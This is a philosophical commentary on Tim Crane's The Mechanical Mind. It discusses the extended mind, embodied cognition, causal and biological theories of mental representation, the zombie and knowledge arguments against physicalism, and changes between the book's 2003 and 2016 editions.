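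The second part depends on an example of two people who want to go to a museum. Inga remembers the address and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook he always carries, where he writes down useful information, and sets off too. We say that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she remembered it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. It is constantly available to him, and he trusts it without question. They think that denying it is a belief just because it is on paper would be a prejudice about location. Chalmers later wrote that his iPhone was already part of his mind. Fodor quotes the passage in *Where is my mind*, his London Review of Books review of a book by Clark.

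The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa emphasise how much Otto's notebook differs from biological memory. One difference, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Extended Mind* reports, is that Otto has to read and interpret the notebook before he knows where to go. It is simpler to say that Otto believed all along that the address was in his notebook, and came to believe that the museum was at that address when he looked. Clark and Chalmers think this adds a needless step, since nobody explains Inga's trip by her belief that the address is in her memory. But Otto does take a step that Inga doesn't, because he has to open a book. The reviewer doubts, rightly it seems, that either side can win until they agree on how to tell a part of a cognitive system from something the system merely uses.

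The argument for the extended mind assumes a causal picture of the mind. Otto's notebook is supposed to count as part of his mind because it causally links his past experience to his present behaviour. For Wheeler, the question is where in space the physical things that realise mental states are. Some of them could be outside the person even if the computational theory is true. Wilson defends "wide computationalism", the view that some of a person's computations extend beyond the person. A simple example would be a child writing down the carried one in a sum, because the next step of the calculation depends on the mark on the paper.

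*The mechanical world picture*, however, defines the mind as "a natural part of natural organisms", and a notebook is not part of an organism. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Crane would have to drop that phrase, but he could keep the rest of the definition, which mentions neither the head nor the brain.

### Embodied cognition

Defenders of embodied cognition say the body has a larger role in thinking than cognitive scientists used to assume. *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* distinguishes the claim that the mind extends past the brain into the body from the claim that it extends past the body into the world. Someone could accept the first claim and still deny that Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

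The claim has to be stronger than that bodies matter, since *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, concedes that no sensible cognitive scientist ever thought the body and the world completely irrelevant. The best argument for a stronger claim comes from tasks in which movement replaces calculation. To catch a high ball, a fielder could in principle work out its path from its speed and angle and then run to where it will land. An easier method is to keep running so that the ball appears to rise at a steady rate, which brings the fielder to the right place without having to predict where that is. A theorist who considered only the brain might look for a calculation that the fielder never makes.

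The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Supersizing the Mind* describes an imaginary sceptic who can accept all this and deny that anything follows about the boundaries of the mind. For the sceptic, there is still a mind and a body, and the mind is good at adjusting to the body it has. The fielder's brain has less to work out, but it still has to track the ball and control the legs, so the example does not show that legs think. More radical theorists say that skilled action of this kind needs no mental representations. If that were true of thought in general, it would undermine the question Crane's book starts from, though bodies and their movements would still belong to the world of causes. The fielder's skill is weak evidence for such a general claim, because the fielder can see the ball, but a belief about China cannot depend on keeping China in view.

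Crane is sympathetic to part of this. In his review of Descombes he wrote that he feels himself to be "an embodied agent, immersed in the social world", and that he finds it hard to draw sharp lines between his abilities to act, perceive and think. He held that any theory of mind has to respect this fact about experience, but he did not infer from it that the mind has no inner mechanism. He also thought that those who believe in such a mechanism can accept that it is people who think, not their brains. He quoted Noam Chomsky, who says this and adds that brains "provide the mechanisms of thought".

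Descombes challenges the mechanical view more directly than any claim about where the mind is. He holds that having a mind is a matter of taking part in a culture, and that norms, not causal laws, structure this participation. If he is right, there are no psychological laws of the kind the mechanical view needs, inside the head or outside it. Crane's main reply is that Descombes contradicts himself by saying that thinking of something is not a relation to it, since people can think of unicorns, but also that mental phenomena exist only "outside, in the public world". This is a problem for Descombes's version of the view, but someone who gave up his claim that thinking is not a relation could still hold that norms, not causes, make a mind what it is.

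## Whether representation and consciousness can be explained in other terms

Unlike most things in nature, such as a stone rolling downhill, thoughts can be mistaken. Someone might think, for example, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Anyone who hopes to explain representation wholly in non-mental terms has to explain how a brain state could be wrong about something. The fifth chapter of the 2003 edition deals with attempts to do this.

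### Causes and the problem of error

Smoke is a sign of fire because fires cause smoke, and no mind is involved. Perhaps a thought about horses is a brain state that is related to horses as smoke is to fire. In the simplest theory of this kind, which Fodor called the "crude causal theory", a symbol in the language of thought denotes whatever causes it to occur.

The theory is more attractive than its name suggests. It relies only on causation, which scientists already use, and causal chains can connect someone's head with a distant country. A theorist who accepts Mentalese has to explain only the simple symbols, because the grammar of this inner language can account for the complex ones.

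The theory that a state represents whatever causes it has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose that horses regularly cause a certain state in Anna's brain, so that the state means "horse". At dusk she sees a cow across a field, and the cow causes the same state. We want to say that she has mistaken the cow for a horse. But on this theory the state means "horse or cow at dusk", so her thought is true. The same reasoning would turn every mistake into a truth, because whatever caused the mistake would become part of the state's meaning.

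Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* also mentions blows to the head among the possible causes of a symbol, so lookalikes are not the only difficulty. A theorist could try to count only what causes the state in good conditions. But which conditions are good depends on what is being seen, since they include daylight for a horse but not for a star. And if "good conditions" just means those in which the thinker makes no mistakes, the theorist is using the notion of a mistake to explain representation, when the aim was to explain both.

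Fodor's answer, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, was that one causal link depends on the other. Cows at dusk cause Anna's "horse" thoughts only because horses do. If horses had never caused them, cows would not either, but horses would still cause them even if cows never did. The thoughts mean the cause on which the others depend. This explains why they do not mean "cow", but its implications for the look that horses share with cows at dusk are less clear. Both animals cause the thoughts through that look, so neither would cause them if the look did not. By Fodor's test, the thoughts might then mean "horsy-looking thing", and Anna would again have made no mistake.

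### Biological functions

Other philosophers appeal to biology. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has that function, so a heart can fail to do what it is for, even though no mind gave it a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that defenders of this approach try to derive the norms of thought from functional "norms" of this kind, which they regard as purely descriptive.

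The philosopher David Papineau defends a version in *Teleosemantics*. On his view, a representation is a state whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions, and it represents those conditions. For example, a rabbit may bolt at every rustle in the grass, though most rustles are only wind. On the crude causal theory, the rabbit's state ought to mean something like "wind or fox". But bolting helped the rabbit's ancestors survive only when there was a fox, so on Papineau's view the state means that a fox is near, and it is usually false. The theorist can say something similar about Anna, provided that evolution or learning gave her state the function of guiding her dealings with horses.

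This is an advance because it makes error possible without mentioning minds, but it may not settle which responses are errors. Whenever bolting helped, the nearby fox was also a predator and, more generally, a danger. If the rabbit's state means "fox", bolting from a wolf is a lucky mistake, but if it means "predator", bolting from a wolf is not a mistake. The history of successful escapes from foxes is consistent with either meaning. A function theorist can reply that a rabbit's thoughts really are that vague. That is believable of rabbits, but people can easily distinguish the thought that a fox is near from the thought that some predator is near.

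The chapter's contents list also includes a section on the related idea of success in action. In a simple version, a belief represents the condition under which acting on it would get you what you want. When you want milk and go to the fridge, your belief that the milk is there is true if going there gets you the milk. But wanting milk is itself a state about something, so the theorist still has to explain desire. Function theorists can try to explain it by saying what desires are for.

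### Complexity and the non-reductive answer

At the end of the 2003 edition, Crane says these reductive theories "foundered on some fundamental problems about misrepresentation and complexity". He describes the problem of complexity more fully at the start of chapter 12 of the 2016 edition. Even if a reductive theory correctly explained error for simple concepts such as water, food or predator, it would still have to explain a concept like baroque architecture. Recognising baroque churches did not help anyone's ancestors survive, and a person can acquire the concept from books without ever seeing one. Reductive theorists tend to postpone such cases as matters of detail. *Teleosemantics* similarly begins with states such as beliefs and perceptions, which convey how things are, and leaves hopes, fears and conjectures for later.

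Starting with simple cases is reasonable in any science, so the complaint is serious only if there is no apparent way to move on to harder ones. The obvious way is to build complex concepts out of simple ones, as the thought that Anthony loves Cleopatra is built out of its parts. For most concepts, though, nobody has found a definition that would identify the parts.

Crane concludes that representation may have to be a basic concept in the theory of mind, one that nobody can analyse further. Correctness would then be basic too, because the idea of representing something already contains the idea of getting it right or wrong. Many philosophers suppose that no purely causal account of thoughts is possible because thoughts can be correct or incorrect. Crane is more moderate, and sees no reason to deny that the mechanisms underlying representation are causal. Something can be basic in a theory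 and still have causes and effects. Electric charge, for example, is governed by laws even though physicists do not define it in terms of anything else.

Fodor would not have been satisfied with this. He thought physicists would never include aboutness in their final list of basic properties, so if it is real, it must turn out to be something else. Crane's best answer is that few concepts outside physics can be defined in physical terms. If geologists and economists can do without such definitions, it is unclear why psychologists should need them.

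In the 2003 edition all this was in a single chapter, which Crane apparently divided among chapters 9, 10 and 12 in 2016. Chapter 12 begins by returning to reductive definitions after what Crane calls a digression through some apparent alternatives to representation and "a few dead ends". The digression probably includes the new chapter 11, on the extent of the mind, since some radical theorists of embodied cognition say that skilled action needs no representations. If so, Crane was not persuaded by their view.

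The same opening lists error and complexity as the reductionist's difficulties, as does the 2003 summary. The non-reductive approach was not new either. Crane had asked in 2003 whether such an approach was preferable, and the old chapter already had a section against reduction. The rearrangement gave the biological material more room and the non-reductive view its own chapter. Crane may have added arguments in those chapters, but the central argument appears to be the same.

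### Consciousness and the causal argument

The chapter that Crane added in 2003 begins with critics' general complaint that the mechanical view leaves out how our minds seem to us. To describe what is missing, Crane borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that a creature is conscious when there is something it is like to be that creature. There is something it is like to be a bat, but not a piece of cheese. "Like" here does not mean "similar to", as it does in "Vegemite is like Marmite". The phrase also covers more than feelings, because there is something it is like to work through a hard problem in your head, even if you have no special sensation.

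Crane then distinguishes two uses of the word "qualia". Some philosophers use it for whatever it is like to have an experience. Others use it for properties of an experience that represent nothing, such as whatever remains of the smell of coffee after you have described everything the smell represents about the coffee. Daniel Dennett and Michael Tye deny that there are qualia in the second sense, but they don't deny that people are conscious. In their view, someone looking at a blue wall is aware only of the wall and its blueness, not of anything further in the mind. If they are right, explaining consciousness largely means explaining representation, so explanations of consciousness face the same difficulties about error and complexity.

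The chapter's case for physicalism rests on two assumptions. The first is that mental states have effects in the physical world, as when a headache makes someone reach for an aspirin. The second is that every physical event results from purely physical causes, a principle known as "the causal closure of the physical". If the headache were not physical, the movement of the hand would have a non-physical cause, which would violate the principle. So the headache must be a physical state, presumably of the brain. The argument does not require anyone to have identified that brain state.

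Crane answers the objection that headaches do not seem like brain states with a story about Wittgenstein, who asked why people used to think that the sun went round the earth. A student said that it looks that way, and Wittgenstein asked how it would look if the earth went round the sun. It would look exactly the same. Likewise, if headaches are brain states, the way a headache feels is how a certain brain state seems to the person in it.

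### Zombies

A better objection starts from a contrast with water. Once chemists had discovered that water is H2O, it made no sense to suppose that there could be H2O without water. A description of someone's brain is different, because, in Nagel's words, any such description seems "logically compatible with the absence of consciousness". Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is a perfect physical copy of a conscious person but is not conscious. Crane sets out the argument in four steps:

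1. If zombies are possible, then physicalism is false.
2. Zombies are conceivable.
3. Zombies are possible.
4. Physicalism is false.

The opening claim is hard to dispute. A physicalist holds that conscious states are nothing over and above brain states, either because they are identical to them or because they are wholly made up of them, as a parliament is made up of its members. If an exact copy of my brain could exist without my headache, then the headache is something more than a state of my brain.

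To call zombies conceivable is to say that we can imagine them coherently, not that they exist or that the laws of nature allow them. But people can be wrong about what they have imagined. Crane thinks he can imagine being his brother, but nobody can be someone else, so perhaps he is only imagining himself living a life like his brother's. Someone who claims to imagine water that is not H2O may similarly be imagining a different liquid that looks like water. This explanation is hard to apply to zombies, because anything that feels like a headache is a headache. A physicalist would have to find a different mistake, perhaps in the claim to have imagined the whole brain.

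Physicalists most often attack the step from conceivable to possible. Crane accepts that being imaginable and being possible are different. He cannot visualise curved spacetime, though it is possible, and somebody might imagine an exception to a law of logic, though that is impossible. The argument requires only the weaker idea that imagining something is good evidence that it is possible, just as seeing something is good evidence that it is there. Physicalists can reply that the causal argument shows that imagination has misled us here.

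Crane finds this reply the less plausible of the two. He asks what is wrong with imagination as a guide in this case if it is a good guide elsewhere. He thinks physicalists would do better to look for a hidden incoherence in the zombie story, though he believes there isn't one. He adds that the issues are very complicated.

Crane probably rejects the physicalist's reply too quickly. We generally trust our eyes but overrule them once we have measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion. A physicalist with independent reasons for physicalism can likewise overrule imagination here without calling it a bad guide to everything else. The strength of the reply then depends on the evidence for causal closure, and Crane says he cannot go into the reasons for that assumption in any detail.

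### Louis and the wine

Crane thinks a problem about knowledge remains even if the physicalist wins the argument about zombies. He adapts the "knowledge argument" of the philosopher Frank Jackson, whose own example was a scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has never seen colours. Crane imagines Louis, who knows all the physics, physiology and psychology of taste and every scientific fact about wine, but has never drunk any. When Louis finally tastes a Château Latour, he says he now knows what it is like. He seems to have learned something, and since he already knew all the physical facts, what he learned was apparently not a physical fact.

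Dennett objects that imagining someone who knows a great many physical facts is not imagining someone who knows them all, just as imagining a very rich man is not imagining one who has all the money in the world. Crane answers that you only have to imagine more of the same thing to get from one to the other.

Crane takes the standard physicalist reply more seriously. Someone who knows Orwell and then discovers that he is Eric Blair has learned something, but there is still only one man. Similarly, Louis may have come to know an old fact in a new way, and the change in him may be only a change in his brain. Crane allows that this reply could save physicalism as a claim about what exists. However, the physicalist who gives it concedes that there are truths about how wine tastes that Louis could not have learned from any amount of science.

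Another well-known reply, which the chapter does not discuss, is that Louis gains an ability rather than a piece of information. After the first sip he can recognise, remember and imagine the taste, just as someone who learns to swim can do something new without learning a new truth about water. If that is all he gains, science has left out no truth. Crane would presumably answer that, unlike swimming, "so this is what it tastes like" sounds like something that can be true or false.

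### The conclusions of 2003

Crane ends the 2003 edition with one positive and one negative conclusion. The positive one is that he has found "no powerful argument" against the mechanical view. The examples of zombies and Louis do not refute that view, because it is not necessarily physicalist.

The mechanical view holds that mental states have effects, which is also the first assumption of the causal argument for physicalism. Someone who holds this view and accepts causal closure is therefore under pressure to be a physicalist, and then the zombie argument applies to them too. They could avoid this by denying closure, or by saying that some movements have two sufficient causes, one mental and one physical, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot. Crane recognises that a defender of the mechanical view has to deal with the causal argument, but he does not choose between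 these answers. He describes the mind–body problem as a dilemma in which causation drives us towards physicalism and consciousness drives us away from it.

Crane concludes that there seem to be limits to reductive explanations of the mind. His evidence includes the failure of the theories of representation and the earlier finding that computing is not enough for thinking. He suggests that perhaps we should be content to understand representation and consciousness in their own terms.

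The evidence from representation is more convincing, because each theory people proposed ran into specific problems, though a better theory could still come along. The Louis example supports the conclusion less well, because a scientist could explain exactly why a wine tastes as it does without giving anyone the taste, and we do not normally call an explanation incomplete because it fails to produce what it explains. Crane comes close to admitting this on his last page, where he repeats a remark attributed to Einstein, that science cannot give us the taste of chicken soup, and asks whether it wouldn't be weird if it did.

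Jonathan Knowles reviewed this edition for *Minds and Machines* in "Tim Crane, The Mechanical Mind" (2005). He wrote that Crane handles the field "with a deft touch", and the publisher's page for the third edition still prints his praise for the book's relaxed style. His three references include Jennifer Hornsby's *Simple Mindedness*, which contains a challenge to Crane's positive conclusion. Hornsby accepts that what people believe and want explains what they do, but denies that beliefs and desires are inner items that act causally on one another. If she is right, our everyday success in explaining one another is not evidence of an inner mechanism, and Crane's main reason for the mechanical view is much weaker. The opening of the 2016 edition repeats the causal definition and does not discuss her view.

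### The opening of the 2016 edition

In the opening of the 2016 edition, Crane takes the most reasonable form of physicalism to be the view that the physical facts fix all the others. This is weaker than the physicalism he discussed in the last chapter of the 2003 edition, where he used the word for the view that mental states are identical with brain states or wholly made up of them.

If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not fix who is conscious, so the weaker version is false too. The Louis example does not count against the weaker version, because someone can hold that the physical facts fix how wine tastes without holding that a person could work out the taste from those facts. A physicalist could therefore accept Crane's negative conclusion about reduction and keep the weaker version. Crane calls this version the most reasonable, but that does not commit him to it.

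This should not be read as a change of mind. The 2003 introduction is not freely available, but the last chapter of that edition refers back to an earlier passage on the many definitions of physicalism. The last chapter also contains the image of God as creator, although there God creates only Crane's brain. The remark that the book is not about physicalism fits the 2003 statement that the mechanical view need not be physicalist.

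Crane's doubt about separating thought from consciousness also predates 2016. In 2003 he wrote of "the close inter-relations between thought and consciousness", and gave this as a reason why a defender of the mechanical mind could not ignore consciousness. He contrasted himself with Fodor, who said that he tried never to think about it. The first chapter of the 2003 edition had a section called "Thought and consciousness". Other philosophers' opinions may have changed since then. In his foreword to a reissue of O'Hear's collection *The Philosophy of Mind*, according to the publisher, Crane notes "something of a sea-change" in the habit of treating thought and consciousness as distinct.
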